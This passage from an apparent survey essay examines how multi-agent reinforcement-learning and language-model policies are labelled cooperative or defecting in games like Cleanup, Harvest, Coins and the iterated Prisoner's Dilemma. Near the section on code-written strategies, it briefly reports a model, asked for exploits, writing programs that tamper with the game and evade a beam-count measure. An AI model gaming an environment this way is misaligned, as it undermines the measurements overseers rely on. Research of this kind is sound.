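The largest total is 100, which the players reach when one cleans and the other harvests. A player that only harvests is cooperative by this definition, because its policy would be ideal with a full-time cleaner. A player that alternates does its share of both jobs but is labelled uncooperative, because the best total it can reach is 80. Two harvesters would both be labelled cooperative, even though they would earn nothing together.

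The split is realistic. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) describes one cleaner and one apple collector as the best arrangement in two-player Cleanup. Players in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) arrived at the same division, and the harvester gave the cleaner some reward. But a transfer between players leaves the total payoff unchanged, so a harvester gets the same label whether or not it rewards the cleaner. A player that leaves the cleaning to others, as some of the language models tested by Guo and colleagues did, would also get that label.

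If a cooperative policy had to do well with every cooperative partner, neither harvesting nor cleaning would qualify, because two harvesters earn nothing and neither do two cleaners. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid this problem by assuming that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that if two pairs both reach the largest total payoff, a player from one pair can team up with a player from the other and still reach it. The example breaks that assumption. They acknowledge that without it the players have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem.

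Nguyen and colleagues also assume that both players learn after each episode whether the other's policy was cooperative. Their agents use this information to estimate whether they have let the other player down, and they lose reward if they have. Without these labels, an agent would have to infer from play whether a suitable partner exists for the other player's policy.

### Gaining at the group's expense

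Both of these definitions compare policies with the best possible outcome. Turner (2020), in *What counts as defection?*, compares them with whatever the players are already doing. He starts from a strategy profile, which lists one strategy for each player, and a weight for each player's payoff. A player defects if it switches to another action while everyone else stays put, and two things happen:

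1. The player's own payoff rises.
2. The weighted total of all the players' payoffs falls.

Here is how this works in the Prisoner's Dilemma with equal weights, when player 1 switches.

| Starting point | Switch | Player 1's payoff | Total | Defection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | To defect | 3 → 4 | 6 → 4 | Yes |
| Only player 1 cooperates | To defect | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | Yes |
| Only player 1 defects | To cooperate | 4 → 3 | 4 → 6 | No |
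| Both defect | To cooperate | 1 → 0 | 2 → 4 | No |

The move called "defect" counts as a defection whether or not the partner cooperates, as we would hope. But the second row also includes retaliation. A player that stops cooperating after its partner has exploited it raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, so tit-for-tat counts as defecting whenever it retaliates.

The definition gives a stranger result if the temptation payoff is 8 instead of 4. One-sided defection then earns a total of 8, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation, so exploiting a cooperator doesn't count as defection. But if the victim stops cooperating, the total falls from 8 to 2, so the victim counts as the defector. The usual condition 2R > T + S excludes games like this.

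In Stag Hunt, a player may defect because it doubts that its partner will hunt stag. Suppose each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare, and if they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. Switching from stag to hare raises a player's expected payoff if the chance that its partner hunts stag is below one-half, but it always lowers the expected total. A player that switches for this reason is defecting, even if it would much rather have hunted stag with its partner.

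Turner also notes that nobody can defect in a game where everyone gets the same payoff, because a player that gains makes everyone gain. With equal weights, defection is also impossible in a game where the total payoff is constant, because the total can't fall. Joel Leibo, the lead author of the Gathering experiments, pointed out to him that this matches the proverb "all's fair in love and war".

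### Weights, baselines and mutual defection

The weights can change how a policy is labelled. When a player defects against a cooperator in the table above, it gains 1 and its partner loses 3, so the weighted total falls unless the defector's weight is at least three times its partner's. Turner suggests that the weights might reflect a social agreement or the result of bargaining, but he doesn't say what they should be. Equal weights seem reasonable in Gathering, where both players collect the same apples. They are harder to defend if the players value different things, because doubling one player's rewards has the same effect on the total as doubling its weight.

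The starting profile, or baseline, matters even more. At a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so no switch is a defection in Turner's sense. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Nash equilibrium, so if it is the baseline, two players who keep to it are not defecting. They aren't cooperating either, because he defines cooperation as keeping to a profile despite an opportunity to defect.

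The Cleanup example shows how this could excuse free-riding. If one player harvests and the other alternates, the harvester earns 50 and the other earns 20. Neither can earn more by changing its own policy, so this is an equilibrium and there is no defection from it. But if both players begin by alternating, one that stops cleaning is a defector, because it raises its own return from 40 to 50 and lowers the total from 80 to 70. If the baseline is one full-time cleaner and one harvester, the defector is the cleaner that starts alternating, although most people would sympathize with it. It raises its own return from 0 to 20 but lowers the total from 100 to 70.

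An experimenter can depend less on one baseline by requiring the result to hold against many. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* does something like this by requiring every switch to cooperation to raise the total payoff, although defecting has to benefit the player in only one situation. In its tests of Clean Up, the total jumped when the number of cooperators rose from one to two, because two players must clean at once to reduce the pollution. The same switch can therefore change the group's total payoff by very different amounts depending on how many others are cleaning.

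### Replacing the beam count

Turner proposes his definition as an alternative to calling players defectors because they fire beams at each other. In Gathering, an experimenter would choose a pair of policies that don't fire, measure their average returns, then replace one player's policy with the policy to be labelled. The payoff comparison is the same kind as in Leibo and colleagues' method, but the label now depends on the payoffs. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

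| Player 1's policy | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Defection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful (baseline) | 300 | 300 | 600 | – |
| Attacks effectively | 380 | 150 | 530 | Yes |
| Fires at empty ground | 290 | 300 | 590 | No |
| Attacks but aims badly | 280 | 240 | 520 | No |

Labelling a policy by its effect on everyone's payoffs is better in some ways than counting beam shots. It doesn't penalize stray shots, and it allows for attacks that help the group. If a player in Harvest fires at over-harvesters and the total payoff rises, that isn't defection, however many shots the player fires.

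However, the last player in the table is trying to attack its rival, and it lowers the total more than the effective attacker does. The only reason it doesn't get the label is that it's too clumsy to benefit. Counting beams would have flagged it. The test also doesn't show how a player would respond to an attack, because nobody attacks in a peaceful baseline.

Turner admits that his method still has a "free parameter", the choice of baseline, but thinks it improves on a qualitative measure. That seems right for Gathering, where most people would accept two peaceful players as the baseline. In Harvest or Cleanup, where players can defect without firing, the experimenter would first have to decide what counts as good play.

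### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

A player that wants to respond to defection has to detect it during the game, often from a single action. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a player that does this, which they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works as follows:

1. Before the game, the designer trains two pairs of policies through self-play. One pair learns from the sum of both players' rewards and supplies the cooperative policy. In the other pair, each player learns from its own reward, and this pair supplies the selfish policy.
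2. The player starts with the cooperative policy. At every step, it compares its partner's action with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If they match, the partner has done nothing wrong.
3. If they differ, the player simulates the game many times. In half of the simulations the partner takes its actual action, and in the other half it takes the recommended one. Both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average return is the debit, an estimate of how much it gained by deviating.
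4. The player adds up the debits and keeps cooperating as long as the total stays below a threshold.
5. Once the total passes the threshold, the player switches to the selfish policy for a limited number of steps. It uses further simulations to choose a punishment long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, by a margin the designer sets. Then it clears the debits and goes back to cooperating.

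Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 2.5 and the partner has deviated three times, with a debit of 1 each time. The total of 3 triggers a punishment. If the designer wants the partner to lose more than twice what it gained, the loss must exceed 6 points. If the partner loses 0.15 points per step, the punishment has to last 41 steps.

A higher threshold makes the player more tolerant of errors in its estimates, but it also lets the partner defect more before the player punishes it. Harsher punishment discourages defection but does more harm when the partner is innocent. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, if the estimates contain no errors and the payoffs meet certain conditions, a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever this player is cooperating.

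Unlike ordinary tit-for-tat, this player returns to cooperation after the punishment whatever its partner did in the meantime. Two such players can therefore recover from a misunderstanding, but a determined defector can exploit this player again after every punishment.

### The Coins tournament

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in a game called Coins. Two players, each with its own colour, move around a 5×5 board where coins of either colour appear at random. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking the other's coin lowers their combined score by 1. The players do best together if each collects only its own colour, but each is tempted to take every coin.

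The tournament compared four strategies: always using the cooperative policy, always using the selfish policy, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and a grim strategy. The grim strategy also starts by cooperating, but it plays selfishly for the rest of the game if its partner ever deviates from the action that the grim player's own cooperative policy specifies. Each pairing played 1,000 games.

Lerer and Peysakhovich gave each strategy three scores. Self-match is its average return against a copy of itself. Safety is its return against a selfish player minus what a selfish player earns against another selfish player, so a very negative score means selfish players can exploit it. The incentive score is how much more a partner earns against it by always cooperating than by always being selfish.

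| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Two tit-for-tat players did almost as well together as two pure cooperators, and tit-for-tat was the only strategy against which a partner earned more by cooperating (65) than by being selfish (32). It wasn't completely safe, because it averaged −14 against a selfish player, while another selfish player would have earned 2. In a further experiment, a new selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against tit-for-tat, but learned to exploit its partner when it trained against a pure cooperator.

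The results for the grim strategy are the most relevant to labelling. It was supposed to cooperate with cooperators, but its scores were almost identical to those of the selfish strategy. Against a pure cooperator, it earned 109 points while its partner lost 56, the same scores as when a selfish player faced one. It had mistaken the cooperator for a defector and spent most of the game punishing it.

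Lerer and Peysakhovich found a similar pattern in a version of Pong where a player who scored gained 1 point and the opponent lost 2, so the players did best jointly by keeping the ball in play. The grim strategy again scored about the same as the selfish one. But the evidence that tit-for-tat rewards cooperation is weaker in this game. Tit-for-tat's incentive score was only 2.5, and in the full tournament results a cooperative and a selfish partner both averaged −4 against it.

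### Judging by value or by action

The grim strategy failed because there are many ways to cooperate. Suppose the partner's own coin is two squares to the right and two squares up. There are six shortest routes to it, each four steps long. If the grim strategy's cooperative policy would go right first, a partner that goes up first has already deviated, and the grim strategy defects from then on. For tit-for-tat the debit is about zero, because the partner collects the same coin at the same time by either route.

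When the partner heads for a coin of the wrong colour, most of the debit comes from the last step, when it picks the coin up. Until then it could still turn back, and in the simulations it does. So the player checks every action but judges each one by its effect on the partner's return.

This is close to Turner's test, with cooperative play as the baseline. If the cooperative policies maximize the total reward, a deviation that benefits the partner must either lower the total, which makes it a defection when both players are weighted equally, or transfer reward from one player to the other. Neither method detects a partner that harms others without gaining anything.

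Trained policies rarely reach the true maximum, though, which can make the debit misleading. If the partner finds a quicker route to its own coins than the cooperative policy takes, its return rises, and the player records a debit for an improvement that hurt nobody. The debit can also be negative, and in the published algorithm a negative debit reduces the running total. A partner that wastes time can therefore lower the total, which could offset the debits from later taking the other player's coins.

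Calculating a debit also requires the player to know its partner's rewards and be able to simulate the game. An agent in an unfamiliar environment could do neither, and might have to count actions instead.

### Punishing a different idea of fairness

Judging policies by value helps when partners take different routes to the same outcome, but not when they aim for different outcomes. Stastny and colleagues tested this in a version of Coins where the players must step on some coins together to collect them, while other coins are for one player alone. The total payoff is highest if they always collect the shared coins, but one player then benefits more. A player that cares about equality would sometimes let the worse-off player take a coin of its own.

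Tit-for-tat trained on the total payoff sometimes treated a partner's behaviour as defection and punished it, even though the partner was following a different impartial standard. Separately trained players did only slightly worse than players trained together if they had the same standard, but much worse if their standards differed. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins, which have one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained players typically cooperated.

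Stastny and colleagues then gave the player a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing a deviation, the player checks whether its partner is following another standard, and if so, it picks again from its own list. This raised returns in both of their games with competing standards. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two players' lists had no standard in common. But a flexible player can be exploited, because if it accepts either the largest total or a more equal split, a partner that accepts only the more equal split will always get that split.

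## In how many ways can a policy defect or cooperate?

Under the tests described so far, a player that shoots its rival and a player that never goes near the river can both count as defectors. They harm different players at different times, and a measure that detects one can miss the other. Cooperators also differ, sometimes so much that two of them fail when they play together.

### Six ways to defect

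For each of the four games, the table lists the main ways to defect, who loses from each, and a measure that would fail to detect that defection.

| What the player does | Who loses, and when | A measure that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a rival (Gathering) | The rival, until it returns | How long the apples last |
| Strips a patch (Harvest) | Everyone who would have eaten there later | Beam use |
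| Takes the last apple (Harvest) | The same players, for the rest of the episode | Harvesting rate |
| Never cleans (Cleanup) | The players who clean, throughout | The group's total, if others clean enough |
| Guards a patch (Harvest) | The players it keeps out, for as long as it guards | Apples left on the map |
| Hunts alone (Wolfpack) | The partner, at the moment of capture | Number of prey caught |

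In Gathering and Wolfpack, defection causes harm quickly. In Harvest, the harm can take so long to appear that a player who strips patches just looks productive over the first 50 steps. In Cleanup, a player who never cleans can look harmless for a whole episode if enough others clean.

Guarding a patch is the hardest of the six to classify. In the experiment by Perolat and colleagues, the lone tagger harvested its territory sustainably, so it would score highly on measures of restraint. Such a player may also hardly need to fire once its rivals learn to stay away. How much the others lose depends on the map. Where walls left each rich area with a single entrance, the first player to learn to guard one took most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the areas were equally rich, but when apples grew faster in one of them, the others never caught up. On the other hand,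 the players outside the lone tagger's territory stripped the apples they could reach, so they would probably have stripped its patch too.

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) count a player in Harvest as defecting if it takes the last apples or zaps a player that isn't defecting. Players can therefore punish defectors without being labelled defectors themselves, but one player's label now depends on another's. Suppose two players zap each other and neither has taken a last apple. The rule allows either one to be labelled the defector, since the other was then right to zap it. For their Schelling diagrams, Demir and colleagues used a simpler rule, under which cooperators couldn't pick apples in sparse areas or zap anyone.

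### Meet first, or wait by the prey

Leibo and colleagues saw wolves in Wolfpack cooperate in two ways that can't be told apart by counting the wolves at each capture. In one, the wolves first found each other and then hunted the prey together. In the other, a wolf found the prey first and waited for its partner before capturing it.

The two styles demand different things of a wolf, though. Wolves that meet first have to find each other on a map that each sees only in part, then stay together during the chase. A wolf that waits has to keep close to a moving prey and pass up a reward it could take at once, which is riskier because its partner may never arrive. An experimenter could distinguish the styles by recording the distance between the wolves when the first one reaches the prey.

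### Is it harder to cooperate or to defect?

Whether defecting or cooperating is harder depends on the game, and Leibo and colleagues consider this one of the main things a payoff matrix leaves out. Defecting is harder in Gathering, where it means attacking the other player, and cooperating is harder in Wolfpack, where it means hunting together. That would explain why a larger neural network made players defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. No one could have predicted this from the payoffs alone, since both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix.

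Defection depends on experience as well as capacity. Players that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less in both games, so the Gathering results don't show that better learners attack more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, extra experience helps a player dodge more than it helps an attacker aim, and that in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more chance to learn to coordinate.

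Neither the cooperative nor the defecting label always goes with coordination. In a narrow corridor, a player may need to coordinate to let its partner through or to block a rival. Even peaceful gatherers need some coordination to avoid walking to the same apple.

In Harvest, Perolat and colleagues' agents left apples unpicked early in training only because they were bad at harvesting, but a measure of restraint would still score them as restrained.

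### Strategies written as code

A policy's rules are easier to read in a program than in a trained network. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model writes a policy in Python, ten players run copies of it, and the model revises it three times after receiving the results. The model is instructed to maximize the average reward per player. In some runs its feedback includes only that average, and in others it also includes measures such as equality.

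Two of the resulting programs for Gathering divide the map into territories, but counting how often players fire their beams would give them opposite labels. One assigns each square to the player that can reach it soonest, so the borders shift as players move. Players pick their own apples, wait near spots where apples will return, and never fire. The other gives each player a fixed vertical strip and adds combat rules. A player fires whenever one more hit would remove a rival, chases wounded rivals up to eight squares away, and flees when it is one hit from removal itself. This fighting looks like greed, but all ten players run the same code and the model had no reason to favour any of them, so for the model's purposes the fighting wastes time.

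For Cleanup, one program sends more players to the river as pollution rises. In another, only four of the ten players ever clean, each starting at its own pollution level, from 15% to 45%. All ten run the same policy, yet player 0 starts cleaning first and player 2 always free-rides. An experimenter would have to decide whether to apply the label "cooperative" or "defecting" to the program alone or to the program together with a player's number.

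In a follow-up, Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, had a coding agent rewrite the instructions and tools of the model that writes the policies. The agent aimed to raise either the group's total or the return of the worst-off player. The programs for Cleanup, where each cleaning shot costs a point, organized the work in three ways:

- **Fixed cleaners.** The lowest-numbered players always clean, and others join them as waste builds up.
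- **Rotating cleaners.** A few players clean at a time, and the duty moves on every 50 steps. In Gemini's version three players clean at once, so each of the ten cleans for 300 of the 1,000 steps.
- **Synchronized cleaning.** Everyone cleans once waste passes 22% and goes back to harvesting when it drops below 8%.

The table shows how four of the programs did. An equality of 1 means that all players earned the same.

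| Strategy | Model that wrote it | Group's total | Equality | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cleaners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,250 | 0.61 | −182 |
| Rotating cleaners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,190 | 0.98 | 296 |
| Rotating cleaners | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,930 | 0.83 | 154 |
| Synchronized cleaning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 2,210 | 0.97 | 200 |

Gemini's two programs earned almost the same total, but under the first, at least one player lost 182 points so that others could eat. All four runs that were optimized for the worst-off player produced rotation or synchronized cleaning, and none of the four optimized for the total did. Over any 50 steps, though, a rotating team also has a few cleaners and a majority who look like free-riders, so it takes a longer record to distinguish it from a team in which the same players always clean.

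Equality alone would also be a poor guide. A competing method, which improves only the model's instructions, once produced a team in which everyone cleaned and nobody ate. The team's equality score was 1, the maximum, but each player lost nearly 290 points.

Gallego points out that none of these players had to resist temptation, because a single program controls all ten and can see the whole map. The strategies solve a scheduling problem, and a selfish player might abandon any of them.

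Code also allows defection that the game's designers never intended. When the experimenter asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find exploits, it wrote five programs that tampered with the game. Some of its methods moved a player straight onto apples or made a rival's time-out infinite. A player can use an infinite time-out to remove a rival for good while keeping a beam-use rate of zero.

### When cooperators don't fit together

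Suppose one wolf always goes to the middle of the map to meet its partner, and the other always waits beside the prey. Either policy can work when both wolves use it, but if the prey is not in the middle, these two may wait in different places until the episode ends and catch nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich rule out such cases by assuming that cooperative policies are interchangeable.

Suppose players 0 to 4 run Gemini's rotating program from Gallego's published code, and players 5 to 9 run its fixed one. The fixed program leaves cleaning the river to the lowest-numbered players, so players 5 to 9 all harvest until waste passes 25%. The rotating program is designed to have three of the ten players cleaning at a time, but only players 0 to 4 follow the rota, so only one or two clean. Players 5 to 9 would look like free-riders, even though they are running the program with the highest total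 in the table.

Even when players agree on who does what, they can still disagree about who should get what. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that an outcome one agent considers fair may look like exploitation to another, even when both know all the payoffs. In its example, two standard rules for dividing gains conflict. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

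In an invented example, two players can harvest 100 apples between them, but the second is too slow to pick more than 40, and neither gets any without an agreement. The Nash solution gives the faster player 60 apples and the slower one 40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player about 71% of its maximum, or roughly 71 and 29 apples. If the slower player expects 40 apples but gets 29, the faster one appears to have taken 11 that weren't its own. For the same reason, the tit-for-tat players that Stastny and colleagues tested punished partners that were following a different impartial standard.

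Some demands are harder to defend. Stastny and colleagues imagine a choice between two outcomes, one giving the players payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other giving them 1 and 11. If the second player insists on the second outcome, that player gains 1 point, the first player loses 14, and the payoffs become less equal. No impartial standard supports this demand, so calling it uncooperative seems fair.

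### The same conduct from unequal players

The slow picker in the last example is at a disadvantage however it behaves. Demir and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma asymmetric if any of the four payoffs (R, P, S or T) differs between the players. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence.

| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
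|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | 1 year, 6 years | 3 years, 5 years |
| **First prisoner defects** | 0 years, 8 years | 2 years, 7 years |

The second prisoner has the earlier conviction, so if it defects while the first cooperates, it still serves five years and the first serves three. Anyone who took the shorter sentence as a sign of defection would wrongly conclude that the first prisoner defected.

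In their unequal version of Coins, the low-reward player earns 0.5 points per coin and the high-reward player earns 1.5. When the other player takes its coin, the low-reward player loses 1 point and the high-reward player loses 3. The table shows the effect on the total.

| Whose coin | Who takes it | Low-reward player | High-reward player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-reward player's | Its owner | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
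| Low-reward player's | The other player | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| High-reward player's | Its owner | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| High-reward player's | The other player | +0.5 | −3 | −2.5 |

Demir and colleagues measure cooperation here by the share of coins that match a player's own colour, so either player counts as less cooperative if it takes the other's coins. But the total is the same whoever takes the low-reward player's coin. Under Turner's test, a player defects only if the total falls, so only the low-reward player would count as a defector for taking the other's coin. Most people would probably also object to the high-reward player doing this, since it gains at the poorer player's expense.

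Differences in ability matter too. In one version of Harvest, half of the players have a wider beam, so they can remove more rivals with the same number of shots.

Inequality can also create a motive to attack. Demir and colleagues trained ten players in Harvest, five earning 0.5 points per apple and five earning 1.5. When the players had a built-in preference for equal rewards, both types zapped equally often, but the high-reward players spent more time out of the game. The low-reward players were evidently targeting them, because removing a richer player narrows the gap. Counting how often each type zapped would not have revealed this. When the players instead had the aversion to falling behind that Hughes and colleagues used, the low-reward players incurred such large penalties that they stopped moving, and the others took the remaining apples. The players who stood still took nothing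 from anyone, but it would be odd to credit them with restraint when the penalties had stopped them from moving.

As a remedy, Demir and colleagues compare players by how well each is doing within its own range of rewards, from 0 at its lowest point so far to 1 at its highest. In the prisoners' game, mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both. They also gave fairness more weight in the most influential players, and let players estimate how others were doing from what they saw and heard nearby. With these changes, the low-reward players no longer singled out the high-reward ones. However, the range covers only rewards a player has actually received. If rivals have always kept a player away from the good patches, it will seem to have little potential, and the comparison will hide the mistreatment.

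### One score or several?

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately track a game with mixed motives. They proposed four measures: efficiency (the group's reward per step), equality, sustainability, and peace (the average number of players not in time-out). Using several measures helps most when opposite faults give the same score. In Cleanup, a team with too few cleaners can earn the same average reward as a team with too many. Low sustainability suggests too few cleaners, while low equality suggests too many. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gemini's average efficiency in Cleanup rose from 1.79 to 2.75 when it was given all four measures. In Gathering, where the model could already tell from the average reward what to fix, the extra measures made almost no difference.

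These four measures describe groups, and individual policies require different ones. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of language models in mixed-motive games, includes a measure of reciprocity, which is the chance that a player cooperates after its partner cooperated minus the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat scores 1, while a player that cooperates at random half the time scores about 0, even if both cooperate equally often overall.

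Using several measures makes results harder to compare. Gemini's team with fixed cleaners beats its rotating team by 60 points in total, but its worst-off player does 478 points worse. Ranking the two teams means deciding how much each difference matters. Comparing games is harder still, because the measures often have no common unit. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues count cleaned tiles in one game and gold mined in another. *M3-BENCH* combines its indicators into weighted scores, leaving out any that don't apply to a game and rescaling the remaining weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, dropping the third indicator raises the first two to 0.625 and 0.375. The same score in two games can therefore be based on different indicators.

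Even measures with the same name can differ. If one of five players earns everything, the equality formula that Perolat and colleagues use gives 0.2. The formula in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives 0, because it divides by one less than the number of players. Both formulas can also give odd values when players can lose points. One early program in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* had an equality of −15.9.

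Stastny and colleagues compare games without choosing a single standard of fairness. Under each standard they accept, they score an outcome from 0 (a complete breakdown) to 1 (the best possible result), then keep the highest score. If the standards are the total payoff and the lower of the two players' payoffs, then in the concert game going together to either Bach or Stravinsky scores 1, and going to different concerts scores 0. This works for measuring how often agents reach some defensible agreement. But the score depends only on payoffs, so two wolves that met first and two that waited by the prey would get the same score if they earned the same rewards. Experimenters who want to compare conduct still have to report the separate measures, and readers can't combine those into one score without choosing weights.

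## Does a policy keep its label when its partners change?

Ten copies of Gemini's fixed-cleaner program make a productive team, but if only players 5 to 9 run the same program, they look like free-riders. An experimenter can observe a policy only alongside co-players, so a measured rate of firing, cleaning or cooperating describes the policy and its co-players together. How much the partners matter is easiest to see in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because you can work out what a policy will do with any partner with simple arithmetic.

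### Two pairs that always cooperate

A grim-trigger player cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, and so do two unconditional cooperators. Both pairs produce the same record of play, however long the game, because they differ only in how they would respond to a defection that never happens. Game theorists call such a response "off the path of play".

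The difference between grim players and unconditional cooperators appears once someone defects by mistake. Suppose each player has a 1% chance of doing so in any round. Two grim players will reach their first mistake after about 50 rounds on average and then enter a long run of mutual defection, whereas two unconditional cooperators will keep cooperating after a mistake. An experimenter who watched only 20 rounds would see no mistake about two-thirds of the time, and would then have no evidence about which pair was which.

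The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes simulated populations in which successful policies spread. Grim trigger usually took over more than half of the population when players made no errors, but policies close to it did badly when players sometimes erred.

A player could learn about its partner by defecting on purpose, but this can lower its payoff. The encyclopedia describes a tournament entrant, Li, who considered a three-move test that could identify many common policies. The test opens with a defection, which ends any chance of cooperating with a grim player. Li instead used six rounds of tit-for-tat, which put less payoff at risk but was less informative, since tit-for-tat can't distinguish between partners that never defect first.

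Grim trigger can also get the opposite label with different partners. In the Coins tournament, it scored almost the same as a selfish player because it misclassified a cooperator's different route as defection.

### Taking three times the gain

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes a family of "extortionate" policies. An extortionate player cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, while keeping most of the benefit. In the paper's example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the player bases each move only on the previous round. The table lists the extortionate player's move first, so CD means it cooperated and its partner defected.

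| Previous round | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | Own gain over 1, minus 3 × partner's gain over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column gives the player's chance of cooperating, minus 1 if it has just cooperated and minus 0 if it has just defected. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the player's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the one in the third, so the last column averages zero too. Therefore, the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

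Against an unconditional cooperator, only CC and DC occur. The player moves from CC to DC with probability 2/13, or 4/26, and back with probability 7/26. In the long run, there are seven CC rounds for every four DC rounds, so the player cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) ÷ 11, or about 3.73, and its partner averages (7 × 3) ÷ 11, or about 1.91. Their gains over 1 are 2.73 and 0.91.

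Against a constant defector, the player may cooperate for a few rounds, but after the first mutual defection it never cooperates again. The table shows long-run results for these two partners and three others, calculated the same way.

| Partner | Extortionate player cooperates | Extortionate player's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
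| Plays tit-for-tat | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Plays the same extortionate policy | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat guarantees both players the same long-run average payoff, and the extortionate policy guarantees that one player's gain is three times the other's. Both guarantees can hold only if both gains are zero. This explains the result for tit-for-tat, which may be surprising because tit-for-tat cooperates when its partner does. Two extortionate players that begin by cooperating reach permanent defection after about seven rounds on average.

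An experimenter who had seen this policy only with unconditional cooperators might call it fairly cooperative. With those partners, a player that cooperated at random in 7 of every 11 rounds would have the same cooperation rate and produce the same average payoffs for both players. With a constant defector, though, the random player would keep cooperating at that rate, averaging 0.36 while its partner averaged 3.55. Results with unconditional cooperators therefore cannot distinguish a policy that exploits generous partners from one that is easy to exploit.

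*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relationship between a policy's four probabilities of cooperating. Checking this relationship requires estimating all four. An unconditional cooperator never defects, so games with it provide no evidence about the probabilities for CD and DD.

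The partner's behaviour may not reveal the extortion either. A partner that cares only about its own score does best against an extortionate player by always cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated partners that made small changes to raise their own scores, and all of them ended up giving an extortionate player its maximum score. People can behave similarly. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs and, once they had learned the game, cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones.

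When a policy's partner changes, labelling the policy by payoffs can give a different answer from labelling it by conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a policy that holds its partner's average payoff at exactly 2 whatever the partner does. Its chances of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. By the same calculation as before, it cooperates in 67% of rounds with an unconditional cooperator and 25% with a constant defector, although both partners average 2.

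### Niceness, forgiveness and retaliation

One response is to describe how a policy reacts rather than how often it cooperates. Robert Axelrod, who ran influential tournaments of the repeated game in the 1980s, attributed tit-for-tat's success to being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving, and clear enough for other players to predict. These traits separate grim trigger, which is nice and retaliatory but not forgiving, from an unconditional cooperator.

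In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) measured such traits when language models played against 240 established policies. Some games lasted 50 rounds, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Forgiveness was the share of a partner's defections that a player answered by cooperating in the next round, and retaliation meant answering with a defection. They measured niceness by how often a player cooperated in the first round. This is weaker than Axelrod's definition, since a player that cooperates in the first round and then defects unprovoked would get a perfect score.

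The models scored as nice, ready to retaliate and generous, and performed about as well as the best established policies or better. They usually settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative partners and moved towards defection with partners that often defected. A researcher who tested a model with only one of these groups could have called it a cooperator or a defector, depending on the group. The study also compares the models with ten people, but gives contradictory accounts of whether the models or the people adapted faster when a partner changed its policy.

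A policy's traits still depend on its partner. The extortionate player forgives about 15% of defections by a partner that plays at random. In the long run, it forgives none by a constant defector, because it sometimes cooperates after CD but never after DD, and play against a constant defector soon settles into DD. The situation that would reveal a trait may also never arise. Singh and colleagues list both forgiveness and retaliation as zero for the unconditional cooperator, probably because nobody defected in those games and there was nothing to forgive or punish.

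The four probabilities completely describe a policy that looks back only one round, whoever its partner is. Changing the partner changes only the situations the policy faces. A player in Harvest can face too many situations to list, so experimenters have to choose which ones to test.

### One model, two kinds of company

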